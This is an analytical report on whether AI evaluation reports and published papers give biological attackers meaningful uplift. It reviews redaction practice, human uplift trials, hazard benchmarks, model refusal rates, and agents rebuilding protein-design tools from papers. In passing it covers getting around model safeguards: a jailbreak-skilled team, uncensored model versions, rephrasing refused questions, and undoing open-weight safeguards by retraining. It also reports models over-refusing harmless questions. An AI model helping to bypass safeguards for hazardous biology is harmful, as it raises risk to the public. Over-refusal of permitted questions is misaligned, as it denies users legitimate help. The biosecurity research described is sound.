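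Suppose a project needs three pieces of information. Having all three raises a group's chance of success by six percentage points (an invented number), while having only one or two doesn't raise it at all. Three labs each publish a different piece. If each lab checks its own report without considering the other two, all three reports will seem harmless, even though together they add six points. This is the reverse of the earlier example, in which ten labs had all made the same finding.

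Later technology can also make published information more dangerous. Crawford and colleagues point out that researchers put the genome of a deadly virus online before anyone could print DNA cheaply. The published genome was not particularly dangerous then, but it is more dangerous now, and Expert 1 in the 80,000 Hours series doubts that anyone can take it back. Premises about what an attacker could do with a report today don't cover what the same attacker could do with it in ten years.

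One answer is to restate the premises for all reports at once. If every piece is public or available from a model, an attacker can already collect the whole set, perhaps with the model's help. Premises 1 and 2 then hold, at least for attackers who know which pieces to collect. Premise 3 would still need checking, because findings that are useless individually may be useful in combination.

The skeptic's better answer is that much of a report goes out of date. A score or a weak safeguard belongs to one model, which the developer may repair or replace within months, while a genome stays accurate. The Frontier Model Forum accepts this reasoning for specific vulnerabilities. It would let evaluators share them more widely after a repair or after a set time, such as 12 months.

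**What the reports leave out.** Evaluators filter their reports before publishing them, so finding nothing that would help an attacker in any of the published versions would be reassuring only about those versions. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, for example, withholds its private targets, its exploit instructions and the full records of what the AI agents did. ARC Evals removed complete transcripts and its more detailed accounts of where the agents were strong and weak.

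In biology, the filtering starts even earlier, with the choice of what to test. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, researchers often test models on harmless stand-in tasks, because a realistic study of weapons development could break national security laws or international treaties. Data on how states use AI in this area is often classified.

The filter can also get stricter as the results get worse. Under the Forum's guidelines, researchers who find that a model has crossed a danger threshold may publish little more than the overall level of risk. Some experts want fuller disclosure when a developer claims that its model *lacks* a dangerous capability. If developers follow this advice, the most detailed public reports will tend to be about the least worrying results. The published record would then look harmless however serious the withheld material was.

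The skeptic can fairly answer that the argument was always about reports as developers publish them, with redactions. But then it supports only continuing to publish redacted reports. It gives no reason to redact less, because showing that the redacted reports are harmless doesn't show that the full versions would be.

Redaction also doesn't prove that the missing material is dangerous. ARC Evals redacted its report even though its own best guess was against doing so, because some reviewers had significant concerns and there was no consensus. SecureBio gives the companies whose models it tests only summary statistics, so that they cannot tune a model to particular questions. Ho and Berg found companies omitting facts that could hardly have helped anyone do harm. The withheld parts could be better or worse than outsiders imagine, and the five premises don't settle which, because they are about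 published reports.

**Small chances of extreme harm.** Whether an uplift is negligible depends on how many attacks are attempted and how much harm each success would do. Suppose a report raises each attempt's chance of success by one in a million, and people make 100 attempts a year at an attack that would kill ten million. The report then adds 1,000 expected deaths a year. If the attack would kill ten people instead, the same uplift adds one expected death every thousand years.

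Lewis and colleagues weigh two real cases this way. For a pair of 2013 papers on an apparently new toxin, the worst case they foresaw was a new weapon of terror, not a global catastrophe, and they lean toward at least limited disclosure. For a 2001 experiment on an animal virus, the worst case was a human epidemic that vaccines would not stop, so they think the reasons for disclosure may have to be stronger. They also treat uncertainty as a reason for caution, because underestimating a hazard usually does more harm than overestimating it.

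A strict skeptic will say that the uplift is exactly zero, so multiplying it by ten million still gives zero. That follows from the strict reading of the premises, but no trial could tell zero from one in a million. A more moderate skeptic can point out that the objection would also count against textbooks. A good biology textbook surely raises someone's chance of success by one in a million, and hardly anyone wants to ban textbooks. We accept the risk because textbooks do so much good, so a report's benefits have to be counted too.

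Those benefits also grow with the size of the disaster. In the example above, a report that helped defenders cut the yearly chance of the ten-million-death attack by one in 10,000 would offset the whole expected toll. Secrecy can prevent such benefits. The researchers who described the toxin in 2013 reported that existing antitoxins did not work against it, and they withheld its genetic sequence because there was no treatment. This also limited how many other groups could work on a treatment. When other laboratories eventually obtained the bacteria that produce the toxin, their results contradicted the claim about the antitoxins. Withholding the sequence had made it harder to discover that the danger was smaller than it first appeared.

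## How much is already in papers, textbooks and forums

The skeptic's first premise is that the technical content behind an evaluation report is already public. Whether that is true depends on what "public" means. Take a harmless project, baking rye bread in a town 3,000 meters up a mountain. The baker needs to know that dough rises faster in thin air, that water boils there at about 90°C, that rye ferments faster than wheat, and that flour from the local mill needs extra water. Facts like these can be public in four senses:

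1. They exist somewhere that anyone may look. The fact about the flour is in an old post on a baking forum.
2. A person who needs them can find them. The post doesn't mention rye or altitude, so the baker would have to suspect the flour before searching for it.
3. A person who finds them can tell that they are correct. Another post claims that the same flour needs less water, and a beginner has no way to choose between the two.
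4. Someone has already put them together. No recipe allows for all four facts at once, and a baker who adjusts for each of them separately will probably get a bad loaf.

An experienced baker needs only the first two, because experience supplies the rest, but a beginner needs all four. So even if every fact in a document is public in the first sense, the document can help someone by making the facts easier to find, trust or combine. In the earlier formula, *q* (the chance that an actor would get the knowledge anyway) is close to 1 only when the knowledge is public in every sense that actor needs.

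### Counting sensitive papers

Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *The Biosecurity Blind Spot*, tried to measure how much sensitive biology is public. They collected the titles and abstracts of 52,713 papers posted in 2024 and 2025 on bioRxiv, a server for preprints, which are papers released before peer review. They then searched these for terms from US and international control lists, such as the names of regulated pathogens and toxins, and found 2,361 matching papers. They gave the newest 1,000 of those, fewer than 2% of the papers collected, to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to score.

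GPT-4.1 scored each abstract from 0 to 5 on 17 criteria. Nine concern what US policy calls dual-use research of concern, meaning research that someone could readily use to cause harm. Three concern pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential. Sharma and colleagues wrote the other five to catch operational detail such as production methods. The model scored every abstract three times, each time with the criteria in a different order, and an abstract counted as flagged if its average score on any one criterion reached 3.

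It flagged 232 of the 1,000 papers. If the other 1,361 are similar, the total would be about 550 flagged papers in two years, or 1% of everything collected.

A flag means less than it might seem to, because a score of 3 requires only "clear contextual evidence", such as a choice of experiment that implies a concern not stated in the abstract. One criterion is whether the research involves a pathogen that could spread widely among people, and much ordinary work on such viruses would meet it.

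The count also depends heavily on which model scores the papers. On the same set of papers, GPT-4.1 gave an average score of 1.16, and another OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b, gave 0.19. Repeated runs of GPT-4.1 agreed fairly well on whether an abstract involved a dangerous pathogen (0.78 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). They agreed poorly on whether it gave a route to making or acquiring one (0.33), information an attacker would care about far more. Sharma and colleagues did not have a large group of human experts check the scores.

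Other errors make the count too low. The keyword search misses papers that use different words, and abstracts leave out the methods sections, supplements and code, where most of the usable detail would be.

The screening shows that open biology papers regularly cover the subjects that worry evaluators, so it supports premise 1 in the first sense. Sharma and colleagues say they measured what is available, not what anyone could do with it. Someone without training would still have to work out which few of the 550 papers mattered.

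### Questions with answers to look up, and questions without

Benchmark writers also have to decide how close to stay to public material. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) publicly released a set of multiple-choice questions on biological, chemical and cyber weapons. (WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. The first version had 4,157 questions and a later one 3,668.) The questions cover knowledge that leads up to, is close to, or is part of what an attacker would need, and the biology questions draw on published papers. Li, Pan and colleagues say that even the more practical biology topics are mainly things a low-skilled person could readily find online.

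The researchers still filtered the questions strictly. Experts flagged anything they considered sensitive, two more experts checked each biology and chemistry question, and outside lawyers helped check the set against US export controls. The researchers removed 122 biology questions and kept them as a private test.

Two openly available language models, both modest even by 2024 standards, scored 65.5% and 76.3% on the published biology questions, where guessing would give 25%. They did about as well on the private questions. Models like these learned most of what they knew from public text, so most of the answers to the private questions were probably already public, at least in the first sense.

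The filtering still had a purpose. A question's inclusion in WMDP marks a fact as relevant to weapons and gives readers reason to trust the answer, because at least two experts from different organizations checked every question. Publishing the 122 would have made those facts easier to find and trust. But a set of separate facts does little for the fourth sense. Li, Pan and colleagues warn that a model with a high score may be unable to combine facts into the steps needed to make a weapon, and a human reader could have the same trouble.

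LAB-Bench, which the nonprofit FutureHouse released in 2024, tests everyday research skills, such as finding a result in a paper, reading a figure, looking something up in a database and spotting the mistake in an altered protocol. FutureHouse did not write it with weapons in mind, but developers have used parts of it in their biological tests. The answers mostly come from published papers and databases, so a biologist with enough time could work them out.

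SecureBio wrote the questions in its Virology Capabilities Test so that nobody could simply look up the answers. The test covers how to rescue failed experiments, which papers seldom record. Most of the questions also involve an image, which makes them harder to search for. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes the performance of an AI model called Beam, gives the number with images as 172 of 279.

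The expert virologists' average of 22.1% probably understates what they knew, because the harder version of the test gives no credit for partly correct answers. But they had internet access, so the score is still strong evidence that a search engine can't supply everything working scientists know.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* says the test excludes explicitly hazardous material, so these are not weapons secrets. An answer that nobody can look up may still be public in the first sense. GPT-6 Astra scored well above the experts, and because language models learn mainly from public text, it may have pieced answers together from passing remarks in papers and forums. It may also have reasoned them out, or learned them from material that its developer commissioned from experts. We can't tell which from the score, but it would be surprising if none of this knowledge had been online.

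### What people found when they searched

In January 2024 two groups published trials in which people planned parts of a biological attack, some using only the internet and others using an AI model as well. Both trials are out of date as evidence about AI models, but what they showed about the internet is still useful.

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reports a study run with Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy. The participants were 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. The experts with GPT-4 used a special version that didn't refuse dangerous questions. Everyone did five written tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat. Graders who didn't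 know which tools a participant had used marked the answers on a 10-point scale.

With GPT-4, the experts' accuracy rose by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25. Neither gain was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for the number of comparisons, though OpenAI notes that a test of total accuracy alone would have given a significant result. The trial was large enough to detect only very large effects. It can't show whether the experts gained more because of their training or because their version of GPT-4 was less likely to refuse questions.

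A side finding has held up better. OpenAI saw from the participants' search histories that finding detailed protocols and troubleshooting advice, even for quite dangerous pathogens, was "not as difficult as we anticipated". It concluded that a lack of laboratory access and skill is more likely to hold attackers back than a lack of information. This is probably the best direct evidence that hazardous material is public in the second sense as well as the first.

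But participants who could find a protocol did not necessarily produce a good answer. On four of the five tasks, very few people scored 9 or 10, with or without GPT-4. More time would probably have helped, since they spent only 20 to 30 minutes on each task and anyone who missed an early step lost the credit for later ones.

OpenAI treated the assembled material as sensitive. It withheld the full set of tasks and the scoring rubrics, and it based each task on a different process and pathogen so that nobody could combine the answers into a plan for one weapon. Participants signed confidentiality agreements and were warned in training that what they wrote could help an attacker even if all of it came from open sources. OpenAI also limited the number of participants, partly so that fewer people would see the material. These precautions show that OpenAI did not assume the assembled answers were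 harmless just because it had found the underlying information online, though they don't prove that the answers were dangerous.

The other trial gave people much more time. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) reports an exercise by RAND, an American policy research institute. Twelve teams of three had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours per person, to plan a biological attack in one of four scenarios. RAND aimed to include someone with biology experience in each team. Four teams had only the internet, and the other eight also had one of two language models from mid-2023. Experts scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless).

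The teams with a model averaged 3.30, and those without one averaged 3.52. The 0.22-point difference could easily be chance (p = 0.64). With so few teams, the published figures are compatible with anything from a loss of about 1.2 points to a gain of about 0.8.

Mouton and colleagues concluded that the models added little to what was already on the internet, but the internet was not enough for a good plan either, and no plan was rated "satisfactory". The plans had to be practical as well as biologically sound, so some of their weaknesses had nothing to do with science. The rules also barred printed books and sources in other languages. Still, teams of researchers had weeks to search public sources, and the plans they produced had serious flaws.

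Several teams had trouble judging what they found, and a team that can't tell a good answer from a bad one has little reason to keep looking. One member said that a paper would give them 90% of what they needed, but teams that used a model reported that checking its answers elsewhere used up the time it saved. One team was confident it had the information it needed, but its plan scored lowest of the twelve. Its scenario was also the hardest biologically, so misplaced confidence may not be the reason for the low score.

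An extra team outside the twelve got the highest score, 5.24. RAND had chosen its members for their skill at getting around a model's safeguards, but they got little help from the model. Mouton and colleagues credit the biological part of the team's plan to careful reading of academic papers, which they call a more reliable and perhaps more concerning resource.

This supports premise 1, though the score is less impressive than it looks. Four experts judged the plan instead of eight, and it didn't go through the discussion stage that lowered the other scores by more than half a point on average. A similar drop would have put it behind the best of the twelve teams. Two other extra teams, which knew little about biology or language models, came last and third from last among all 15.

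Other researchers warned against reading too much into the two trials. Walsh (2024), writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, thought that neither was conclusive. Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues (2024), in *Prioritizing High-Consequence Biological Capabilities in Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Models*, said that both studies were small and that their results could not be applied to later models. In 2025 RAND published a paper with the opposite message, Brent and McKelvey's *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*. These warnings do less to weaken the evidence about what is on the internet, since most of the papers that participants found in 2023 are still online.

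### Rating how hard facts are to combine

The trials suggest that putting facts together is harder than finding them. *SciHazard* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to rate the two difficulties separately. The researchers wrote 2,400 hazardous questions in 12 fields, put them to AI models, and built an automated system to score the answers. Part of the score measures how much an answer adds to what is already public.

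Suppose that a model has given the mountain baker a complete recipe. The scoring system, which is itself built on a language model, first breaks the recipe into at most ten claims that someone could check. It labels each one high, medium or low according to how much it matters to the result. It then runs up to three web searches for each claim, looks at the top five results of each search, and gives the claim two ratings. Coverage is how easily the claim turns up. The synthesis barrier is how hard it would be to bring together the separate sources that the claim depends on. The ratings might come out like this (the examples are invented):

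| Claim in the recipe | Coverage | Synthesis barrier |
|---|---|---|
| Water boils at about 90°C at this altitude | Easy | Low |
| The local mill's flour needs extra water | Easy | Low |
| The old village bakery rested its dough overnight (from an out-of-print cookbook) | Hard | Low |
| With this flour and at this altitude, let the dough rise for 50 minutes and bake it for longer than usual | Moderate | High |

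A fixed rule then turns the ratings into a grade from N1 to N4. The grade rises with the share of claims that are hard to find, weighted by importance, and with the number of claims that have a high synthesis barrier. Finally, a reviewing model reads the whole answer and can move the grade by one step. It has instructions to watch for answers in which every fact is public but the combination would be hard to reproduce. N1 means common knowledge. N2 means material that is easy to find online, so the answer only saves effort. N3 means the answer would have taken someone with relevant training days to work out. N4 means the material is extremely hard to get or contains new reasoning.

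To check the system, three doctoral students in the relevant field graded each of 173 answers by hand, spending about an hour and a half on each. Their agreement with one another on this part of the score was 0.77, on the same kind of scale as before, compared with 0.57 when they rated an answer's overall harm. The system's agreement with the students was 0.72 to 0.74 with the two best grading models. When those models graded answers directly, without the searches and separate ratings, agreement was only 0.31 to 0.40.

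Li, Xiong and colleagues tested 31 AI systems, whose average grades ranged from 1.2 to 2.3. A typical answer to a hazardous question was therefore around the level of "easy to find online". This is good evidence that premise 1 holds for typical answers, but weaker evidence that it holds for the rare N4 answer, which can't be seen in an average and could do the most damage.

The method probably also makes facts look easier to find than they are, because each search starts from the answer. A search to check the claim about the flour would use the mill's name and "extra water", and the forum post would come up immediately. The baker doesn't know that the flour is the problem, so he or she would never type those words. The coverage rating measures whether someone who already knows a fact can confirm it, which is easier than discovering it.

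SciHazard rates the answers of AI models, but a developer could apply the same two ratings to a draft evaluation report. A model's score on a virology test would be impossible to find elsewhere before publication, but it would have almost no importance to an attack. A full scoring rubric for a hazardous task could be important to an attack even if each line were easy to find in some paper. The complete list, with an expert's judgment of which steps matter, might have a high synthesis barrier. Someone who checked the rubric line by line would miss this and conclude that it was all public.

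### Does public availability cancel the risk?

Before either trial appeared, the pseudonymous blogger 1a3orn set out the skeptical view in *Propaganda or Science*, an essay attacking the evidence behind proposals to restrict openly released AI models. Under its "principle of substitution", people who want to restrict a model because of the information it provides should have evidence that humans can't easily get the same information another way. There is no point in stopping a model from explaining gunpowder, for example, when an encyclopedia already explains it. The essay's "blocker principle" adds that lacking the information must be a real obstacle to making a weapon. Whether it is depends largely on how much of the difficulty is practical skill.

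The essay mainly criticized research that had tested what people could get from a model but not what they could get from a search engine. A commenter called "a g", who had co-written one of the criticized papers, accepted much of this. Without a comparison group, the paper could not show that the models of the time made an attack easier for non-experts.

A commenter on *Propaganda or Science*, a g, thought that pointing to textbooks and journals "completely misses the mark", because a model is useful mainly as a cheap expert tutor. As a newcomer to a biology laboratory, a g had mostly needed help with questions such as how to check whether a step had worked, which a senior student used to answer and a model now could. Another commenter compared this with programming, where everything needed to build a web application is online, but learning it takes hours and asking a chatbot is much easier.

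A third commenter objected that usefulness alone is not enough of an argument, because paper and electric light would also be useful in a weapons laboratory and nobody proposes to ban them. This commenter wanted evidence that AI helps more with weapons than with things in general. Someone else replied that it is better to compare how much AI helps attackers with how much it helps defenders.

Both sides accept that a large inconvenience matters, since the principle of substitution applies only when another source would do "with only a little inconvenience". They disagree about how large the inconvenience is, and for whom. If 90% of the groups that wanted a certain fact would find it in a journal and recognize it as correct, *q* is 0.9, and a document containing that fact would still help the other 10%. The search histories from OpenAI's trial suggest that *q* is high for individual protocols,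 but the scores in both trials suggest that it is much lower for a complete and correct plan.

The argument about tutors, the strongest reply to the skeptic, hardly applies to evaluation reports. Unlike a model, a report can't answer follow-up questions or adjust to what the reader already knows. It could still show an attacker which of many papers matters, confirm that a doubtful claim is true, or list everything that has to go right. The redacted reports that developers now publish do very little of this. Premise 1 is therefore much easier to defend for these reports than for the rubrics and transcripts behind them.

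The public evidence on this question is also likely to favor the skeptic, because someone can show that a hazardous fact is public by citing the paper it appears in, but no one can give an example of a fact that isn't public without making it so. A SecureBio employee said in the discussion of *Propaganda or Science* that biosecurity researchers often base their views partly on examples they consider too dangerous to share. The employee admitted that this is a bad situation, because a researcher who has misunderstood a secret example is still wrong. 1a3orn replied that people who want laws passed on the basis of secret evidence have to be "absolutely above reproach" in the rest of their reasoning.

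Evaluators could test premise 1 without revealing the exceptions. Li, Pan and colleagues tested models on their 122 withheld questions and published only the scores. Evaluators could similarly turn the redacted parts of a report into questions, give them to vetted volunteers who have only a search engine, and publish only how many questions the volunteers answered correctly and how long they took.

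## What a document adds once a capable AI model is at hand

Anyone who can download an evaluation report can also question an AI model. The skeptic's second premise is that models will supply whatever papers and forums do not. That would make a report redundant only if people with a model get well beyond what the internet alone offers, and a document adds little once they have the model. Researchers have tested the first condition directly. The best test of the second used papers about scientific software rather than evaluation reports.

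### Novices with and without models

In February 2026 researchers from Scale AI, SecureBio and two universities published *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, a study of biology tasks that people can do at a computer. They recruited 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten of them, who had studied subjects such as English, film and psychology, worked through questions from six benchmarks, alternating between tasks with AI models and tasks with only the internet. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and could program, and most of them did a single long coding task, either with AI models or with only the internet.

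In the internet-only condition, participants had to avoid the AI summaries in search results. In the AI condition, they could choose among leading models from mid-2025, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and compare the answers. They had up to 90 minutes per question on most written benchmarks and up to 13 hours for the longest coding task.

With the models, accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, or to about three and a half times its level without them. The paper's summary gives the increase as 4.16 times more accurate, with a 95% range of 2.63 to 6.87, but that figure is a ratio of odds. On SecureBio's virology test, the novices scored 27.7% with models and 5.1% without. On a similar test about human pathogens, they scored 41.3% with models and 10.4% without.

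Experts using the internet but no AI had taken four of the benchmarks. Novices with models beat them on three and scored lower on molecular biology, with 25.3% against the experts' 32.5%. The comparison favors the novices somewhat, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. Ten people did all the written tasks, and some participants had experience testing AI models, so other novices might gain more or less. But the difference between the two conditions is large, and newer models score higher. GPT-6 Astra's score of 55.78% on the virology test is about twice what these novices scored with 2025 models.

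This changes the baseline for judging what a report adds. People in the internet-only condition could read any online paper, forum or evaluation report, and they got about one answer in twenty right. One more online document would not normally help them as much as the models did. Part of the reason is that a model can act as a tutor. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) also notes that the internet is full of contradictory and misleading information. In Anthropic's planning trials, people with Claude 4 models wrote plans with far fewer critical failures than people with only the internet, but they used versions without safeguards, which the public doesn't have.

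### A task that came with the right paper

The models made no measurable difference on one of the eight benchmarks in the novice study, a long virology design task done on paper and in code. The researchers gave every participant the published paper describing the underlying method and two hours to study it. People with only the internet scored 58.2%, and people with models scored 53.4%. The researchers think that, because the paper was supplied, participants had to read the literature but no longer had to find it.

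If the explanation is correct, it counts against the skeptic's view, because a single well-chosen document gave novices much of the help they would otherwise have got from a model. An evaluation report that named the right source for a hazardous task might help its readers in the same way.

The evidence is thin, though. Nobody attempted the task without the paper, so the lack of gain could have had another cause. About 15 people took part, and the researchers accidentally left a required part out of the instructions, so they had to grade the final answers on seven criteria instead of ten.

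A skeptic could reply that the researchers also gave the task to AI models working alone, with web access but without the paper, and the models that didn't refuse consistently found and cited the right literature. So a pointer to a paper may help someone with only a search engine a lot but add very little for someone whose model can do the searching.

### When a model refuses or gets it wrong

This argument holds only if users can get the model to help. In the novice study, 89.6% of participants with models showed no sign of difficulty getting past the safeguards in place in mid-2025. That figure comes from an AI system's classification of what participants wrote, not from a count of refusals. The same classification recorded a model refusal for 22% of participants in the internet-only condition, who should have had no model to use, so it is probably unreliable on this subject.

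*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) makes refusals easier to measure with a SecureBio benchmark of 542 questions written by experts. A model should refuse 398 of them when the general public asks, and answer the other 144, which are harmless or fall just short of hazardous. Across 52 models, the share of hazardous questions refused varied by more than 90 percentage points, and most models answered at least some. Marshall and colleagues point out that someone refused by one model can ask another. An attacker is therefore limited to the most capable model that will answer, which may be much weaker than the most capable model that exists.

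The strictest safeguards tend to be on the strongest models. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports that by November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 was refusing about 99% of the hazardous questions, while Grok 4.7 was refusing about 80%, down from 88.5% a month earlier. Safeguards can also tighten after release. When SecureBio retested Gemini 3.1 Pro, its refusal rate had risen from 46% to 74%, apparently because Google had added or strengthened a filter around the model. These rates are for questions asked directly, so someone who persists and rephrases might get more answers.

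Strict safeguards also block harmless questions. In late October, Opus 5.5 answered only 37.3% of the questions it should have answered, though a week later it answered 56.7%. A published document has no such filter, so it is equally open to students and attackers, and it can help both on subjects where the best models won't answer questions.

This advantage is partly temporary. Some developers release their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone can run and alter a copy. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) put the capabilities of such models about six to twelve months behind those of closed ones, and noted that modest further training could usually undo their safeguards. If the lag is still about that long, a report containing information that only a guarded model could otherwise supply gives attackers a head start of perhaps a year. The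 head start may last longer if no model can supply the information, because waiting won't necessarily make it available.

Models also make mistakes. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went back over the conversations from a 2025 laboratory trial and found that the models had often given wrong advice, even about a step that required only a computer. Models from 2026 no longer made several of those mistakes. A novice is badly placed to notice such errors. In the February study, people who had used a model and declared themselves 100% confident were right only about 45% of the time. (Without a model the figure was about 35%.)

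An accurate document helps a reader who has a capable model, even if it contains nothing new, because the reader can check the model's answers against it. For example, a rubric written by specialists could settle which of two conflicting answers is correct. About half of the participants with access to models expressed uncertainty when they compared answers from different models. But such checks become less useful as models become more reliable.

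Many of the novices also got less out of the models than they could have. On the molecular biology benchmark, the best model working alone scored 49.2%, almost twice what novices scored with a choice of models. On LAB-Bench, the best model scored 60.5% and the novices 42.2%. Some of that gap comes from comparing average people with the best model, picked afterward. The rest is room for improvement that doesn't depend on biological facts. Novices could have closed some of it by choosing a better model or knowing when to defer to the model, and a detailed evaluation report can contain advice on both.

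### Giving the document to the model

A reader can also give a document to a model, and the document can supply information that the model's training left out. O'Brien and colleagues trained several small language models from scratch, removing text related to biological threats from the training data of some. These filtered models did much worse on questions about the removed subjects, even after long retraining on such text. But when the researchers included the relevant information in the question, a filtered model could use it.

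The models in that experiment lacked the relevant knowledge by design, unlike most leading models. The result is most relevant to knowledge that a model lacks for other reasons, such as information published after the developer collected the training data. A newly published evaluation report is one example.

Agents are models that can run programs and work through many steps alone, so they can do more with a document than answer questions about it. In *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) had agents re-create the analyses in 48 social science papers from a description of the methods and the original data, without seeing the original code or results. Anyone with an agent can now benefit from a methods section, even without the training to follow it.

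In the earlier formula, *U* = (1 − *q*) × *c* × *v*, a model raises *q*, the chance that someone would get the knowledge anyway, which makes a report less useful. It also raises *c*, the chance that someone without the knowledge would find and understand the report, which makes the report more useful.

A capable model can increase or decrease what a report adds, as some invented numbers show. Suppose that before models, 5% of novices would get a certain fact without the report, and 10% of the rest would find the report and understand it. Then 0.95 × 0.10, or about 10% of novices, learn the fact from the report. If a model raises the first figure to 60% and the second to 50%, that share becomes 0.40 × 0.50, or 20%. This is about twice as many as before, even though most novices no longer need the report. If the model instead raises the first figure to 95%, with the second still at 50%, only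 2.5% learn the fact from the report.

Premise 2 is therefore strongest for material that models know and will discuss, and weakest for material that they don't know or refuse to provide but could help a reader apply. Developers can limit that help to some extent by screening both what users enter and what the model produces. Anthropic describes filters that do both, but an altered copy of an open model may have no filters.

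### Rebuilding software from an abstract or a full paper

In October 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and SecureBio published an experiment that varied the detail in a document to test how much it adds for someone who has a capable agent. Some developers of AI tools for biology publish a paper about a tool but restrict access to the tool itself, for commercial reasons or to prevent misuse. AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) explains that these restrictions may fail if an agent can rebuild the tool from what is public.

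Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *ReproBAIT*, chose three tools:

- **ProteinMPNN** takes the shape of a protein's backbone and proposes a sequence of amino acids that should fold into it.
- **A closed-source tool**, which they don't name, designs drug-like molecules.
- **RFdiffusion3** designs new protein structures. It is the most complex of the three, and the researchers tested only one of its functions.

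Four coding agents attempted each task. They were built on Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8, the last two of which have open weights. An agent received either the paper's abstract or the whole paper with its supplementary material. It also had the training data, 12 hours and one graphics processor (GPU), a chip for training AI models. It could use the internet only to install standard software. Each agent made three attempts at each tool under each condition, for a total of 72 attempts.

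The main measure, "reproduction fidelity", is the rebuilt tool's score as a percentage of the original tool's score on the same test. For ProteinMPNN, the test is how often the proposed amino acid matches the one in the natural protein. The original gets 50.9% of positions right, so a rebuilt tool that also gets 50.9% has a fidelity of 100%. For the closed-source tool, the test is the share of its designs that are chemically valid molecules. The averages over three attempts were:

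| Agent | ProteinMPNN, abstract | ProteinMPNN, full paper | Change | Closed-source tool, abstract | Closed-source tool, full paper | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 101.0 | 109.5 | +8.5 | 101.6 | 100.7 | −0.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 82.1 | 90.5 | +8.4 | 100.8 | 99.5 | −1.3 |
| Kimi K3 | 87.1 | 92.0 | +4.9 | 100.7 | 99.2 | −1.5 |
| Qwen3.8 | 67.9 | 76.7 | +8.8 | 100.5 | 99.9 | −0.6 |
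| Average | 84.5 | 92.2 | +7.7 | 100.9 | 99.8 | −1.1 |

For ProteinMPNN, the full paper added 7.7 points on average. On the tool's own measure, that is an improvement from about 43 correct positions in every 100 to about 47. Making three attempts and keeping the best would have added about as much, 8 points on average.

The gain is probably real, but its size is uncertain. A rough calculation from the individual attempts gives a 95% range of about 1 to 14 points for the average gain. Kimi K3's worst attempt was one with the full paper. Without a single poor attempt with the abstract, Qwen3.8's gain would shrink from 8.8 points to about 1.

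The choice of agent mattered much more than the choice of document. With only the abstract, Opus 5 averaged 33 points more than Qwen3.8, about four times the average gain from the paper. Its worst attempt with the abstract (99.4) beat any other agent's best attempt with the full paper (97.7). An attacker in this position would gain more from a stronger model than from a longer document, if the stronger model agreed to help. The researchers also tried Claude Fable 5, which refused, although these tools are common in ordinary research.

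The full paper made no useful difference for the closed-source tool, because the agents matched the original with the abstract alone. That left almost no room for improvement, so the test could hardly have detected a benefit from the paper. The drop of about one point doesn't show that the paper did harm.

No agent clearly reproduced the tested function of RFdiffusion3. GPT-5.6 Sol scored around 100%, but it had built a lookup table of known proteins instead of a tool that designs new ones. Opus 5 scored 57.9% in one attempt with the abstract and 60.0% in one with the paper, but almost all the designs in both attempts used only one of the two common structural elements of proteins. Its other four attempts scored between 0% and 7.4%. Kimi K3 scored zero every time. Qwen3.8 had one good attempt, which scored 54.7% with the paper. The results vary too much for three attempts per condition to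 show whether the paper helped.

Model fees and computing together averaged $12.73 per attempt for the closed-source tool, $19.22 for ProteinMPNN and $31.24 for RFdiffusion3. Someone could make dozens of attempts for less than the cost of a laptop, and this repetition might compensate for some of what a shorter document leaves out.

### What the agents may have remembered

The ProteinMPNN paper dates from 2022 and its code is public, so both may have been in the models' training data. That may be one reason the abstract was nearly enough for the agents.

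Muthupandiyan and colleagues looked for signs of memorization in two ways. First, they had another AI model read the records of all 72 attempts and look for details the agent could not have got from the materials supplied. It found clear evidence of recall in 7 attempts and suggestive evidence in 17 more. Of these 24 attempts, 17 were at ProteinMPNN, 4 at RFdiffusion3 and 3 at the closed-source tool. Second, they measured how much of the agents' code exactly matched long stretches of the original. The overlap was highest, averaging 6.3%, when Opus 5 attempted ProteinMPNN with only the abstract. For RFdiffusion3 it never exceeded 0.3%. They call the results moderate evidence of memorization for ProteinMPNN and little evidence for the other two. How much memorization helped the agents is unknown.

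For material that has been public for years, memorization supports premise 2. If a model has memorized a paper, its users have some access to the contents even if they never find the paper. For a new document, such as a new evaluation report, memorization makes the experiment misleading. The agents given only the abstract may have partly relied on memorized content from the full paper, in which case the 7.7 points understate what the details would add for an agent that had never seen them.

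### From tools to evaluation reports

The experiment compared agents given a full paper with agents given only its abstract, so it did not measure what a document adds over having none. Even the agents with the abstract were told what to build, how the researchers would score it and what kind of data to use. For ProteinMPNN, their instructions also said that a published study had shown the task was possible, and the abstract named the type of model that had worked. An attacker starting from nothing would have to work all of this out, and it may be more useful than the details in the rest of the paper. The two sets of instructions also differed in wording, so the gain may not be entirely due to the paper.

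The experiment also supplied the training data, which someone trying to rebuild a restricted tool would otherwise have to find or produce. Muthupandiyan and colleagues suggest controls on data as one way to limit misuse. The experiment covered only three tools, with a few attempts at each, so its results are a weak basis for predicting what would happen with other software, and an even weaker one for laboratory work.

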